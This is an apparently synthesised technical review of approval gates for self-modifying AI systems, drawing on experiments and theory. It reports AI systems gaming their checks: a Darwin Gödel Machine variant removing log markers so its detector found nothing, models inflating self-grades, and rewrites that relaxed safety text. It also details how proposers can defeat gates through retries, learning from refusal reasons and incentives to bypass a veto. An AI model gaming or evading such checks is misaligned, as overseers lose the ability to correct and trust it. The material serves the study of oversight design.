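So et al. ran 411 self-modification loops under ten gate rules. In 393 of them, a program proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard per round, usually for eight rounds. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the harness freely. The table gives the AppWorld results for five of the rules, each tested in six deletion loops. "Misuse" is the share of trap tasks in which the agent misused someone else's login when the experimenters ran the final harness with Qwen3-30B, a weaker model.

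| Gate rule | Loops that became unprotected | Average final margin | Misuse with the weaker model | Ordinary tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only: accept if the new version solves more tasks | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% | 36% |
| Batch veto: success only, but refuse if any trap in the batch reveals new harm | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% | 41% |
| Audit veto: success only, but refuse if 120 extra trap runs reveal new harm or a rate above 5% | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% | 44% |
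| Removal test: success only, and the harness must stay protected without any one safeguard | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% | 37% |
| Significance test: accept only a statistically significant gain in success | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% | 39% |

The original harness had a margin of 2, solved 40% of ordinary tasks and led to no misuse with the weaker model. Under the success-only rule, four of the six loops deleted every safeguard, without any lasting gain in performance. Most of these changes were accepted by chance, and the same rule accepted edits that changed nothing 36% of the time.

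The audit veto kept every harness protected, but five of its six final harnesses had a margin of 1, so losing one more safeguard could leave them unprotected. No audit of the new version's current behaviour can detect this, because the margin depends on what would happen after a further loss.

One harness from the batch veto shows how a lost margin can lead to harm. The gate had accepted three deletions, which left only the matching rule. With this harness, the agent misused credentials in 2.5% of trap runs when it used DeepSeek and in 57.5% when it used Qwen3-30B.

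The two models relied on different safeguards, so a safeguard that is redundant for one model may be the only effective one for another. Across the final harnesses, Qwen3-30B misused credentials in 2 of 200 runs when the owner label and at least one other safeguard remained, in 9 of 40 with the label alone, and in 89 of 200 without the label.

This result applies mainly to switches to weaker models. Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so an operator would have little reason to use it there. With two stronger models, the harness that retained only the matching rule led to misuse in at most 5% of runs.

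### Why a larger test batch removed more safeguards

The significance test had an advantage in AppWorld, where the safeguards barely affected task success, which may partly explain why it looks like the best rule in the table. The experimenters then changed one OpsSim safeguard so that it interfered with ordinary tasks. The agent had to ask an entry's owner before deleting it, and on some tasks the owner never answered. With the four safeguards in place, the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell by 15 percentage points. All six loops became unprotected when the significance test used batches of 40 tasks, but all six stayed protected with batches of 20.

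The standardised size of a gain explains the difference:

> z = g√n / σ

where g is the average gain in success per task, n the number of tasks in the batch, and σ the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions on a task. The test accepts a change when z is large enough, so doubling n lets smaller gains pass.

The exact test needs at least five tasks that only the new version solves, if none are solved only by the old version. If deleting the safeguard has a 15% chance of fixing each task, a batch of 20 contains three such tasks on average, and at least five about 17% of the time. A batch of 40 contains six on average, and at least five about 74% of the time.

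With batches of 120 tasks, the gate lost protection in five of six loops when the safeguards lowered the score by only 3 points, and in five of six when they lowered it by 8. With batches of 40, it lost protection in none of the loops at 3 points and in one at 8. The evidence for the largest batches is weaker because they reused tasks from a pool of 60. If each task had counted only once, the gate would have rejected four of the ten deletions it accepted.

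Stricter statistics help only against safeguard deletions that pass by luck, because a gate that scores only task success does not count the harm a safeguard prevents. In a 200-round simulation, So and colleagues compared the significance test with a betting test like the one in PACE. The betting test cut the chance of an unprotected harness from 79% to 12% in AppWorld, but only from 84% to 80% in a version of OpsSim where deletions brought large real gains.

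### Direct evidence for a veto on harm

The experimenters also built a version of OpsSim with four kinds of trap, each blocked by exactly one safeguard. Every deletion therefore exposed the agent to some harm, raising the harm rate on trap tasks by 8 to 34 percentage points. Under the success-only gate, agents became unprotected in all six loops. The audit veto rejected all 23 deletions that would have passed on success alone. The agents under this veto kept all four safeguards, solved every ordinary task and did no harm in the final tests.

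This is unusually direct evidence for the value of a veto, because the audit veto used the same success rule and differed only in its power to reject harmful changes. But the test was easy, since keeping every safeguard was the only right answer and did not reduce performance.

The amount of evidence behind the veto also mattered. The batch veto could refuse the same deletions, but five of its six loops became unprotected. It accepted six deletions, none of which caused visible new harm in its batch. Each deletion mattered for only one kind of trap, and a batch of about four traps often lacked that kind. The audit veto avoided this with 600 extra runs in total.

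### How far the results reach

So and colleagues tested two environments, each with one kind of harm and four safeguards. Proposing a deletion in every round shows how a gate responds to pressure, but not how often a real system would try to remove its safeguards. When the language model could rewrite rules freely, it usually weakened them rather than deleting them. Seven of ten accepted edits to safety text relaxed a check. One proposed rewrite told the agent to check an account after login only if it already doubted who owned the credentials.

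Written safeguards may also matter less when a model behaves well without them. In a retail benchmark, experimenters deleted the instruction to ask for confirmation before changing customer records, and DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes.

The experimenters registered 177 predictions, of which 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. Only seven of the 14 tests behind the main claims came out as predicted. Most of the misses concerned the size of an effect, and none reversed a main claim. One miss is important for anyone designing a gate, because the experimenters expected the batch veto to keep every loop protected when there was no redundancy, and it did not. They also expected the audit veto to lose at least one loop in AppWorld, where it lost none. The direction of the main results therefore seems fairly secure, but the exact points at which each gate fails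 are less certain.

### Drift in values

A reviewer can count the safeguards in a prompt, but a model's values have no such list. If each version of a system helps to train or select the next, small departures from the intended values may add up. This is often called alignment drift. Whether it grows without limit depends on how much of the existing drift each round corrects. Let D be the drift so far, d the new drift added per round, and L the share of old drift that survives a round. Then

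> Dₜ₊₁ = L · Dₜ + d.

If L is below 1, drift levels off at d/(1 − L). For example, if each round adds one unit of new drift (d = 1) and corrects 20% of the old drift (L = 0.8), drift levels off at 5 units. If L equals 1, drift reaches 100 units after 100 rounds. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) uses a recurrence of this kind to describe when a self-improving system stays stable.

The case for expecting alignment drift is weak if errors point in random directions, because they partly cancel. A hundred random steps of one unit typically end about 10 units from the start. The case is also weak if each version is corrected against an outside standard, such as a fixed set of human judgements. It is much stronger if selection favours the same kind of error every time, or if each version judges its successor by its own altered values.

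An imperfect alignment test can produce the first of these conditions. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulates models as collections of beliefs. Each belief has one number for how good it looks on an alignment test and another for how much good it does in the world. A belief counts as deceptive if it looks good but does harm. In every generation, models with higher test scores leave more copies, so the evaluator influences selection but never refuses a model outright.

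If ρ is the correlation between the two numbers, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

> 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π.

When the test was uncorrelated with real value (ρ = 0), 25% of beliefs were deceptive at the start, and repeated selection raised that share to about 35%. When ρ = 1, no beliefs were deceptive at the start or the end. In another version, Eicher drew 10% of beliefs from a deceptive cluster, and 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Comparing these two figures overstates the growth, because the 32% also includes deceptive beliefs from the other clusters.

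Steadily improving the test's correlation with real value lowered the final share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 points, but it also lowered the models' test scores. Replacing old questions with ones aimed at common deceptive beliefs reduced the models' average real value when used alone. Combining both changes with mutation of beliefs between generations cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised real value with no clear loss in test scores. The simulation did not test the remedies in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary. It contains no language models, and the values of actual models are unlikely to behave like independent beliefs with fixed scores. The results support the idea that repeated testing can spread traits that merely look good, but they provide little evidence of how fast this would happen in practice.

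### Five checks for a long run

An operator can supplement the gate's decision on each change with checks of the whole run. These checks detect different kinds of loss, so one cannot replace another.

1. Compare each candidate with the original system as well as with its parent. Sahoo and colleagues measure how far a system's answers have moved from those of the first version in meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical distribution. They combine these into an index and stop the process if it exceeds 0.44. Setting up the index took 18 tasks with three rounds each, plus human labels for drift. In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B revised its work on 189 tasks, and the index averaged between 0.32 and 0.35 in the three subject areas. The researchers did not run the same process without monitoring, so the results cannot show that the index prevented any drift. The paper also contradicts itself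 on how many tasks reached a stable result, giving both 27.5% and 91.5%. The principle is still sound for small behavioural losses that add up, but it does not detect a masked deletion, which leaves the answers almost unchanged.

2. Freeze the safety text, so that the proposer cannot edit it. In four AppWorld loops with free rewriting, So and colleagues restored the original safety text before each evaluation. The final agents solved 72.5% of ordinary tasks on average, compared with 60% under the success-only gate, and misused credentials in 1.9% of runs with the weaker model. In OpsSim, freezing only the rule about asking the owner kept all six loops protected and lowered task success by 5 points. The operator has to identify all the relevant text, however. One agent added a tip outside the frozen section that discouraged extra account checks. In a separate trial, the prompt optimiser GEPA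 left every credential rule intact but rewrote the template for notes in two of three runs, telling the agent to log in with the stored details. With the weaker model, those two harnesses led to misuse in 2 and 5 of 40 runs.

3. Test the harness with each safeguard removed in turn. This is the removal test in the table of gate rules. It took 30 trap runs per safeguard and 1,228 runs over six loops. In AppWorld it did not lower task success. In the OpsSim setting where safeguards were expensive, it kept every loop protected but reduced task success by 35 points, because it refused to give up the backup safeguards. Thirty runs are also few enough for mistakes. A version with a true harm rate of 10% still passes about 18% of the time. The test can miss a rule that remains in place with weaker wording, as happened to the matching rule in all three loops with free rewriting.

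4. Re-evaluate the system periodically on a larger budget. This is the remedy that Moser and colleagues propose for their chain of updates. A longer time limit would show that the original solves six tasks and the final version three. For a problem like the one in *HarnessX*, the larger budget should go on more attempts per task, since a fall in reliability from 95% to 70% is much easier to see in 20 attempts than in two. Moser and colleagues do not measure the cost, but it depends mostly on the schedule. If a large evaluation uses ten times as much computation as a routine one and takes place every 50 rounds, it adds 20% to the evaluation bill. How much damage can build up between evaluations is an open question if the proposer adapts to the schedule.

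5. Audit the harness again whenever the underlying model changes. The harness that led to misuse in 57.5% of runs with Qwen3-30B would probably have failed after a handful of trap tasks. One with a 5% misuse rate needs about 60 runs for a 95% chance of revealing at least one case. An audit of 120 runs, the number used by the audit veto, would have cost about $34 with GPT-6.1 Sol, at the $0.28 per AppWorld run that So and colleagues report.

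## Keeping the system from gaming or bypassing the gate

An evaluator that detects 95% of harmful changes when it only writes to a log may detect a smaller share once it has a veto. With a veto, only the changes it accepts take effect, and a proposer that learns from those changes will produce more like them. The proposer will therefore make fewer of the harmful changes that the evaluator recognises and more of those it misses. This possible loss of accuracy is the main argument for passive monitoring.

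Suppose a proposer makes 100 harmful changes a round, of which the evaluator recognises 95. Under a veto, the number it recognises halves each round and the number it misses doubles. After three rounds, it recognises about 12 and misses 40. The detection rate has fallen from 95% to 23%, although the evaluator has not changed.

A passive monitor would still detect 95% of the harmful changes, but all 100 would take effect every round, compared with 40 under the weakened veto. The monitor also stays accurate only if nobody acts on its verdicts. If staff undo the changes it flags, the proposer learns from the ones it missed, as with a veto. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect any useful evaluator to lose accuracy over time, but a weak reason to remove its veto.

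In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) prove a related result for an evaluator with a slightly wrong target. In their model, an agent's behaviour is a single number, the probability of choosing one of two actions. In each generation, the agent creates several variants, each moved a random part of the way towards the evaluator's target. It keeps the variant nearest that target, then learns a little further in the same direction. The agent converges on the evaluator's target, so its error relative to the correct target never disappears. Creating more variants only speeds up the convergence.

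For example, suppose the agent starts at 0.40, the right behaviour is 0.60 and the evaluator's target is 0.80. With the learning and search settings from Lo and Zhao's illustrations, the agent comes within 0.01 of the target after about nine generations if each has one variant, or about five if each has ten. It passes 0.60 on the way and ends about as far from it as it started.

The population in the model eventually recovers because a rival lineage with the right behaviour outgrows the misdirected one. A single self-modifying system has no such rival unless the operator keeps one running. Lo and Zhao recommend that people have the power to reject unsafe modifications as well as observe the results, but they did not test this in their model, which contains no veto.

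### When a model's own grade sets its reward

The effect should be strongest when the proposer writes the verdict. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two small open models. The models learned to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

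- **Control:** an external measure of accuracy set the reward.
- **Honest:** the model also graded its own answer, but the external measure still set the reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model's own grade was the reward.

The result can be predicted from a short proof. If an honest attempt earns at most r on average, with r below 1, and an inflated grade always earns 1, then inflating the grade is better by at least 1 − r. This holds however much weight the model gives to future rewards.

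Africa and Ting define inflation as the average grade a model gives itself minus its average accuracy. On summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it did not. Part of this difference came from worse summaries, since accuracy in the Llama runs was about 0.05 when the grade set the reward and about 0.20 when only the external measure counted. On film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 when the grade set the reward and near zero or negative when it did not. A model could still learn while inflating its grades, as Mistral did in arithmetic, where it reached an accuracy of 0.75.

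The comparison is convincing because Honest and Selfgrade used the same grading prompt and differed only in what set the reward. The remaining 0.55 is harder to interpret because the accuracy measure for summaries counts words shared with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words scores badly and its grade looks inflated. A gate normally uses a separate evaluator, so the experiment is evidence of the effect's direction but only weak evidence of its size in a real pipeline.

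### Twenty attempts at the same gate

A proposer can also defeat an accurate gate by persistence. If the gate's false acceptance rate is δ and its verdicts are independent, the chance that a harmful change passes within k attempts is

> 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ.

If the gate wrongly accepts harmful changes 5% of the time, a harmful change submitted 20 times has a 64% chance of passing. Good changes gain much less from retries. The table's last column assumes a false rejection rate of 4%.

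| Attempts allowed | Harmful changes that pass | Good changes refused every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 0.16% |
| 5 | 23% | under 0.001% |
| 20 | 64% | practically none |

The first remedy is to limit retries. A second attempt is enough for nearly all the good changes that the gate refused by mistake to pass, and further attempts mainly help harmful changes get through. The limit has to count attempts by the purpose of a change or the part of the system it affects, so that a reworded proposal still counts as a retry.

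Verdicts on repeated attempts are rarely independent. If the gate explains each refusal, the proposer can use the explanation to revise the change. Suppose each explanation raises a harmful change's chance of passing by one percentage point, from 5% on the first attempt to 24% on the twentieth. The chance that it passes at least once in those twenty attempts is then 96%. An operator can send the reasons to a person and give the proposer only the verdict, but this makes it harder for the proposer to fix a small fault in a good change.

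*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent designed to learn from refusals. It rewrites its own harness, and problems raised in review go onto its repair list. After 161 days, one deployment, called Hope, had made 1,522 reviewed attempts to edit itself, and reviewers were blocking 63.5% of recent attempts. Many blocked edits were probably just faulty, and learning why they were blocked should improve the next version, but it also shows the agent what reviewers look for.

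The second remedy is to use new tests for each attempt, so that the proposer can't gradually fit its changes to them. But each new set gives a harmful change another chance to pass by luck, so all attempts at one change should share a risk budget. For example, if the false acceptance rate is 2.5% on the first attempt and halves on each later one, the total chance of accepting a harmful change stays below 5% however often the proposer tries.

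The third remedy is to keep one evaluator out of the optimisation and use it only to stop the process when it returns a bad verdict. Its verdicts play no part in choosing among candidates or training the proposer, and they don't appear in anything the proposer reads. The proposer learns almost nothing about this evaluator until a bad verdict stops the process.

This protection also weakens with repeated use. If the reserve evaluator catches 90% of unsafe versions and the operator restarts the process after every stop, an unsafe version has a 41% chance of getting through within five tries. After a stop, the operator should find the cause, return to a version from before the problem began and replace the reserve tests.

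### A candidate that is good if refused and bad if accepted

Better tests cannot make an automated gate right about every possible program. Moser and colleagues treat an agent as a program whose true score is 1 if it halts and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. A gate compares a candidate program with the current one and always accepts or refuses the candidate. It is sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. Theorem 1 states that no gate is both sound and complete.

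1. Suppose V is sound and complete, and let p be a program that outputs 0. Its score is 0.
2. Let q be a program that first runs V on the pair (p, q). If V accepts, q outputs 0, and if V refuses, q outputs 1. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, guarantees that a program can refer to its own description in this way. Since V always halts, q does too.
3. If V accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no improvement on p, so V is not sound.
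4. If V refuses q, then q scores 1 and is an improvement, so V is not complete.

Either verdict contradicts the assumption, so no such gate exists.

In the apparently easier task of Theorem 2, a searcher receives a list of proposals, along with the code that generates it, and only has to return one improvement if the list contains any. Moser and colleagues construct a list with one special candidate followed by copies of p. The special candidate outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 otherwise, so picking it makes it worthless. Picking a copy of p gains nothing, and if the searcher picks nothing, it misses an improvement, because the special candidate then outputs 1.

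Adding randomness to the gate does not avoid the problem. If a gate errs with a probability of at most one third on every input, a program could try all the gate's possible coin tosses and calculate which verdict is more likely. That program would be an exact gate, which Theorem 1 rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists, and a proposer that sees enough verdicts can learn to predict the gate.

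A gate can avoid the contradiction by limiting its tests. In Theorem 3, each candidate has T steps to produce its output, the list of candidates has a fixed length, and the gate skips any proposal that takes too long to generate. The gate can then test every candidate and return the first one that beats the current program within the limit. Because it tests candidates for up to T steps each, the gate itself takes more than T steps to run. The candidate that caused the contradiction has to run the gate inside itself, so it runs out of time and scores 0. The guarantee covers only the score within the limit, which can rise while the true score falls.

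These are worst-case results. They show that every gate fails on some candidate, but not how often a proposer would produce one, so practical gates may still be useful. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, a much older result about what programs can decide about other programs. Safety also depends mostly on soundness, which a gate that requires proofs can achieve, though it misses infinitely many real improvements. The theorems cover only fully automated gates, so they don't settle what gates that involve people could achieve.

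### A detector that lost its evidence

The candidate in Theorem 1 leaves the gate intact, but a self-modifying system may also change something the gate depends on. The Darwin Gödel Machine did this when it removed its log markers. The system, described in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), keeps an archive of coding agents that edit their own code. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%.

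The removal happened in a separate experiment, in which the researchers used the system to reduce made-up reports of tool use. Lo and Zhao recount that the detector relied on the markers, so the version without them scored perfectly without solving the underlying problem. Such changes were more common when the researchers did not hide the checking functions from the agents.

A version that left the detector with nothing to find scored higher, and the system selected for high scores, so gaming the detector did not require any intention to deceive. *Darwin Godel Machine* reports no evidence of malicious behaviour in its agents.

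The case shows why both a gate's code and its evidence need protection. If the markers had come from a program outside the agent, editing the agent would not have removed them. The detector could also have counted missing markers as a failure, so that removing them lowered the score. *Darwin Godel Machine* suggests making part of the system unmodifiable so that it could evaluate the rest and halt it.

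### Whether a system would accept a veto

A sufficiently capable system might deliberately avoid a gate if it expects to achieve more without one. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this choice with a robot and a human. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is good for the human, but it is unsure what that is.

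Suppose an action gains 10 if it is good and loses 20 if it is bad, and the robot estimates a 70% chance that it is good. Acting without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always decides correctly, waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the human blocks the action if it is bad. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 13e, so it is still the best choice as long as e is below about 46%.

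The more certain the robot is, the more competent the human has to be.

| Robot's belief that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Robot waits if the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 − 13e | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | – |

A robot with no uncertainty gains nothing by waiting, even if the human never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result when the human first communicates a preference and the robot uses it to estimate the human's values. The robot never disables its off-switch if the human is fully rational, but if the human makes mistakes, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot with too much uncertainty defers so readily that it becomes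 too inefficient to be useful.

False rejections therefore delay good changes and also make bypassing the gate more attractive, especially to overconfident systems, which need the gate most. Suppose the gate wrongly rejects 4% of good changes and wrongly accepts 5% of harmful ones. A system that is 99% sure its change is good would calculate an expected value of about 9.5 if it uses the gate and 9.7 if it bypasses it. If the system is overconfident and the true probability is 70%, the expected value is only 1 with the bypass and 6.4 with the gate.

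*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) examines a system that treats its goal as settled and assigns no value to being corrected. A human veto is then only a risk to the goal, whatever the goal is. If the goal is worth 100 units and there is a 5% chance of an intervention that would lose 60 of them, the veto lowers the expected result by 3 units. The system has an incentive to weaken the veto if doing so would lose fewer than 3 units.

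Giving the system a benevolent goal, such as human welfare, does not remove this incentive. Harming people would work against that goal, but the system could make a veto less likely without harming anyone. If it adds up everyone's welfare, even harm to the overseers would count for little because there are so few of them. With 10 overseers and 10 million people affected, the overseers make up one millionth of the total.

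Clark's argument establishes the direction of an incentive but not its strength, and Clark accepts that nobody knows how many systems hold their goals in this settled way. The argument also assumes that the system can always compare two outcomes and maximises an expected value. Its conclusion reverses if the system expects oversight to correct its mistakes, which is why the uncertain robot waits. Hope's operators recorded no case of it resisting shutdown, but that record covers only one system over 161 days. Operators cannot easily verify how certain a system is or how much it values correction, so they should not build a gate that works only if the system cooperates.

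### Making the gate binding

A gate is binding if no change can take effect without its approval. This requires keeping the grading code, hidden tests and records out of the system's reach. *Infinity Machine* separates what the agent may edit, such as its prompts and tools, from a "kernel" that it cannot write to. The kernel holds the scoring programs, hidden test data, version archive and spending limits. It scores each solution in a new isolated environment and records tool calls itself, so it doesn't depend on the agent's account of its actions. The kernel rejects any proposed self-modification that alters a single byte of a kernel file before testing starts.

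The version that takes effect must also be the one the evaluator checked. Ouroboros computes a fingerprint of each edit before and after the review, and cancels the commit if the two differ. Any later edit cancels the approval.

The proposer should not have the authority to commit or stop. In Ouroboros, a separate supervisor program handles the emergency stop before the agent processes the message, and the agent cannot raise its spending limit with its ordinary tools. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) applies the same idea to individual actions. A control program issues a single-use permit for one specific action, and the components that carry out actions cannot act without it.

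Finally, a missing verdict has to count as a refusal. Suppose the evaluator fails to finish on 2% of both good and harmful changes. If the gate accepts those changes, a false acceptance rate of 5% rises to 6.9%, and it rises further if harmful changes are harder to evaluate. If the gate refuses them, a false rejection rate of 4% rises to 5.9%. A false rejection is usually easier to correct, because a person can review the change later. The permit system refuses by default, and Ouroboros never records a clean pass if too few of its reviewers respond.

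Settings and exceptions can still weaken a binding gate. The owner of an Ouroboros system can choose a mode that skips the review of the whole codebase, and rollbacks to earlier reviewed versions need no new review. The reviewers are language models, and Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that they can share the agent's blind spots. The agent can also propose changes to the review logic, although the same gate has to approve them.

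### Testing the gate

An operator can measure a gate's false acceptance rate by planting harmful changes among the ordinary proposals. The planted changes should follow the usual route, and a separate safeguard should keep any that pass from reaching the live system. As with trap tasks, if the gate refuses all 60 of 60 planted changes, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate for changes of that kind is below 5%.

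The operator should keep some planted changes from month to month and add others based on recent proposals. If the gate still catches the old ones but misses more of the new ones, the proposer has probably shifted towards changes the evaluator tends to miss. The operator can also switch off the evaluator, delay its verdict and withhold its records, one at a time, to confirm that no change commits in any of these cases.

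*Infinity Machine* reports four cases in which agents working on research problems exploited lenient scoring, usually within one iteration. Two of the scoring programs remained exploitable for a full iteration before the operator fixed them. Hiding the test data from the agents did not help where the scoring rules were wrong. Of the 39 runs that beat their starting solution, eight owed their gain wholly or partly to a scoring program that the operator later corrected.

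In two of the four cases, the agents disclosed the problem in their own reports before the operator noticed it in the scores. Reading those reports was a passive check that revealed what the scoring had missed.

The system later ran in a mode where an agent wrote the verifier. The kernel first tested the verifier on valid examples with known scores and invalid ones it had to reject. A second agent then tried to construct invalid solutions that would pass, and the kernel ran each one through the verifier. In the three completed runs, each verifier withstood 18 to 24 of these attempts. One verifier still ranked worse results above better ones, and none of the checks detected this. Planted errors can show that an evaluator rejects bad candidates, but to test whether it ranks good ones correctly, the operator needs pairs of valid examples in which the better one is already known.

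All these failures occurred in the scoring of research solutions. The gate for self-modifications completed only one decision, rejecting a change because it doubled the cost for a small gain, so there is little evidence of how well it resists gaming.

Soni tests the logic of the gate itself. The method begins with invariants, which are rules that must hold in every situation, and a program checks them in every state of a small model of the system. For self-improvement, there are five:

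- The gate accepts only a strict, verified gain that has also passed adversarial tests.
- The proposer cannot edit the acceptance criteria.
- The operator can reverse any accepted change in one step.
- No change passes on old tests alone.
- The decision depends on externally verified correctness, not on the model's confidence.

The checker found no violations among the 72 possible inputs to the gate. A checker with a bug might also find none, so Soni gave it five deliberately broken versions of the gate, each violating one invariant, and it caught them all. The model of the permit system has 291 states, and the checker caught its broken versions too, finding paths of four to eight steps to the forbidden result. In a run with a small real model, the gate raised accuracy from 20% to 70%. It rejected one candidate that only increased the model's confidence and another that made the model less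 accurate.

Another safeguard lets the system tighten its own policy automatically but requires a person to approve any change that loosens it. The system also has to predict the effect of each policy change, and the gate rejects the change if the prediction is wrong.

The checks cover the rules that connect the components, not the learned models that score risk or generate changes. Even if the model of these rules is correct, the running code may not match it. Soni partly addresses this by replaying recorded activity through the model and rejecting the software build if the two don't match. Soni designed all the tests, and a planned public challenge for outside attackers was not complete when the paper appeared.

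## Approving changes to the evaluator itself

Operators have good reason to revise an evaluator, because proposers learn what it misses and its tests become too easy as systems improve. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, a team centred on the University of Cambridge, found that a long search against a fixed test stalled once the candidates were strong, because they all looked about equally good.

But an evaluator that can be revised can end up approving anything. If a system keeps whichever evaluator gives it the highest score, it will end up with one that gives everything full marks. Smaller revisions can mislead too. Pu and colleagues warn that when a system revises its own evaluation criteria, a higher score may only mean that the criteria now measure something else.

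Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, argues that any definite judgement needs a criterion that stays fixed while the judgement is made. That criterion can be revised later. A designer therefore has to decide which criterion judges a new evaluator and who can change that criterion.

### Rewrites that come with a proof

The Gödel machine, described in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), requires a proof before any rewrite, even a rewrite of the part that approves rewrites.

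1. The initial program has one part that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms, which are formal statements about the hardware, the environment, the program itself and a utility function u. A typical u is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
2. The proof searcher tries out many short programs, each of which can write a candidate rewrite and build a proof about it. The proof instructions can add only axioms, valid inferences and direct observations of the machine's own state.
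3. A checking routine looks for a "target theorem", which has the form

> u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep running the current program).

4. When the routine finds one, it hands control to the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher and the checking routine as well.

Keeping the current program includes continuing to search, so the theorem compares the rewrite with every alternative the searcher might find later. If the axioms are consistent, switching therefore has a higher expected utility than waiting for a better rewrite. The proof also covers later rewrites, because their effects are part of the utility of switching. The machine can change its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better as judged by the old one.

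For safety, this guarantee is only as good as u and the axioms. If u counts only completed orders, the machine could prove that it should delete a password check that takes a second per order. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version that accepts any rewrite provably no worse than the current program. That version could delete the check even if doing so saved no time. If the axioms misdescribe the environment, a valid proof can support a harmful rewrite. If they contradict one another, the machine can prove the target theorem for any rewrite.

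The machine may also delete its proof searcher, the gate that approves its changes. In Schmidhuber's example, the greatest reward comes from repeating one action forever as fast as possible, so the machine may delete the proof searcher to save time. It would first have proved that this was best according to u, but if u was wrong, no later proof search could correct the mistake.

### Why an agent cannot simply trust its successor

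An agent usually can't predict exactly what a more capable successor will do. Alignment Forum's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, whose makers could not foresee its chess moves but knew from how it searched that it was trying to win. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, asks how an agent can reason reliably about such successors. Work on "tiling agents" studies the same problem for a chain of successors that should each keep the original agent's goals.

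Suppose agent A takes an action only after proving that it is safe. A wants to hand over to agent B, which uses the same proof system and follows the same rule. Since A cannot list B's future actions, it has to prove a general statement:

> For every action b, if B proves that b is safe, then b is safe.

Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, rules out this requirement, even though it seems modest because A already relies on the same kind of proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains the theorem as saying that a system that can prove "if I can prove φ, then φ is true" can also prove φ.

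1. Suppose A proves the general statement.
2. For any particular action b, A has then proved "if this proof system proves that b is safe, then b is safe".
3. By Löb's theorem, A can prove that b is safe.
4. Since b could be any action, A can prove that every action is safe, including one that deletes the customer database.

A proof system that proves only true statements cannot prove that everything it proves is true. It can prove that its proofs of a given claim are reliable only if it can already prove that claim. This limit, called the Löbian obstacle, does not depend on any fault in the successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an agent considering a change to its own code cannot even affirm that its present reasoning is sound.

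Löb's theorem may also be an obstacle for the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the benefit of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. But a faster searcher helps only if the machine can rely on the searcher's proofs, and that seems to require the kind of statement that the theorem rules out.

Researchers have proposed several partial remedies:

- **Limit the successor's authority.** *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.
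- **Use a weaker logic.** *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and offers two that avoid this.
- **Reason with probabilities.** Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents keep their properties from one version to the next. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility.
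- **Ask for less certainty.** *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives up full certification and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

In practice, an operator can often avoid the obstacle by not relying on the system to verify itself. Amin proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that modifications carry proofs, so that chosen properties of the system can still be proved after it changes. A separate program can check such a proof. The checker doesn't have to prove its own soundness, because the operator can trust it on other grounds, such as its small size and long use. But the system must not be able to rewrite the checker, or the problem returns.

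### Judging the future by present goals

An agent that could perfectly predict the effects of a change might still judge the change by the wrong standard. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an agent that earns reward for winning at chess. The agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

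Suppose the agent wins half its games, but would win none after the change because it would no longer have any reason to play well. A win counts as 1, and each later game counts for 90% as much as the one before. The maximum score from the next game onwards is therefore 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent, which would value the change very differently.

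| Agent | Utility function used to score the future | Expects its play to change? | Value of making the change | Value of playing on |
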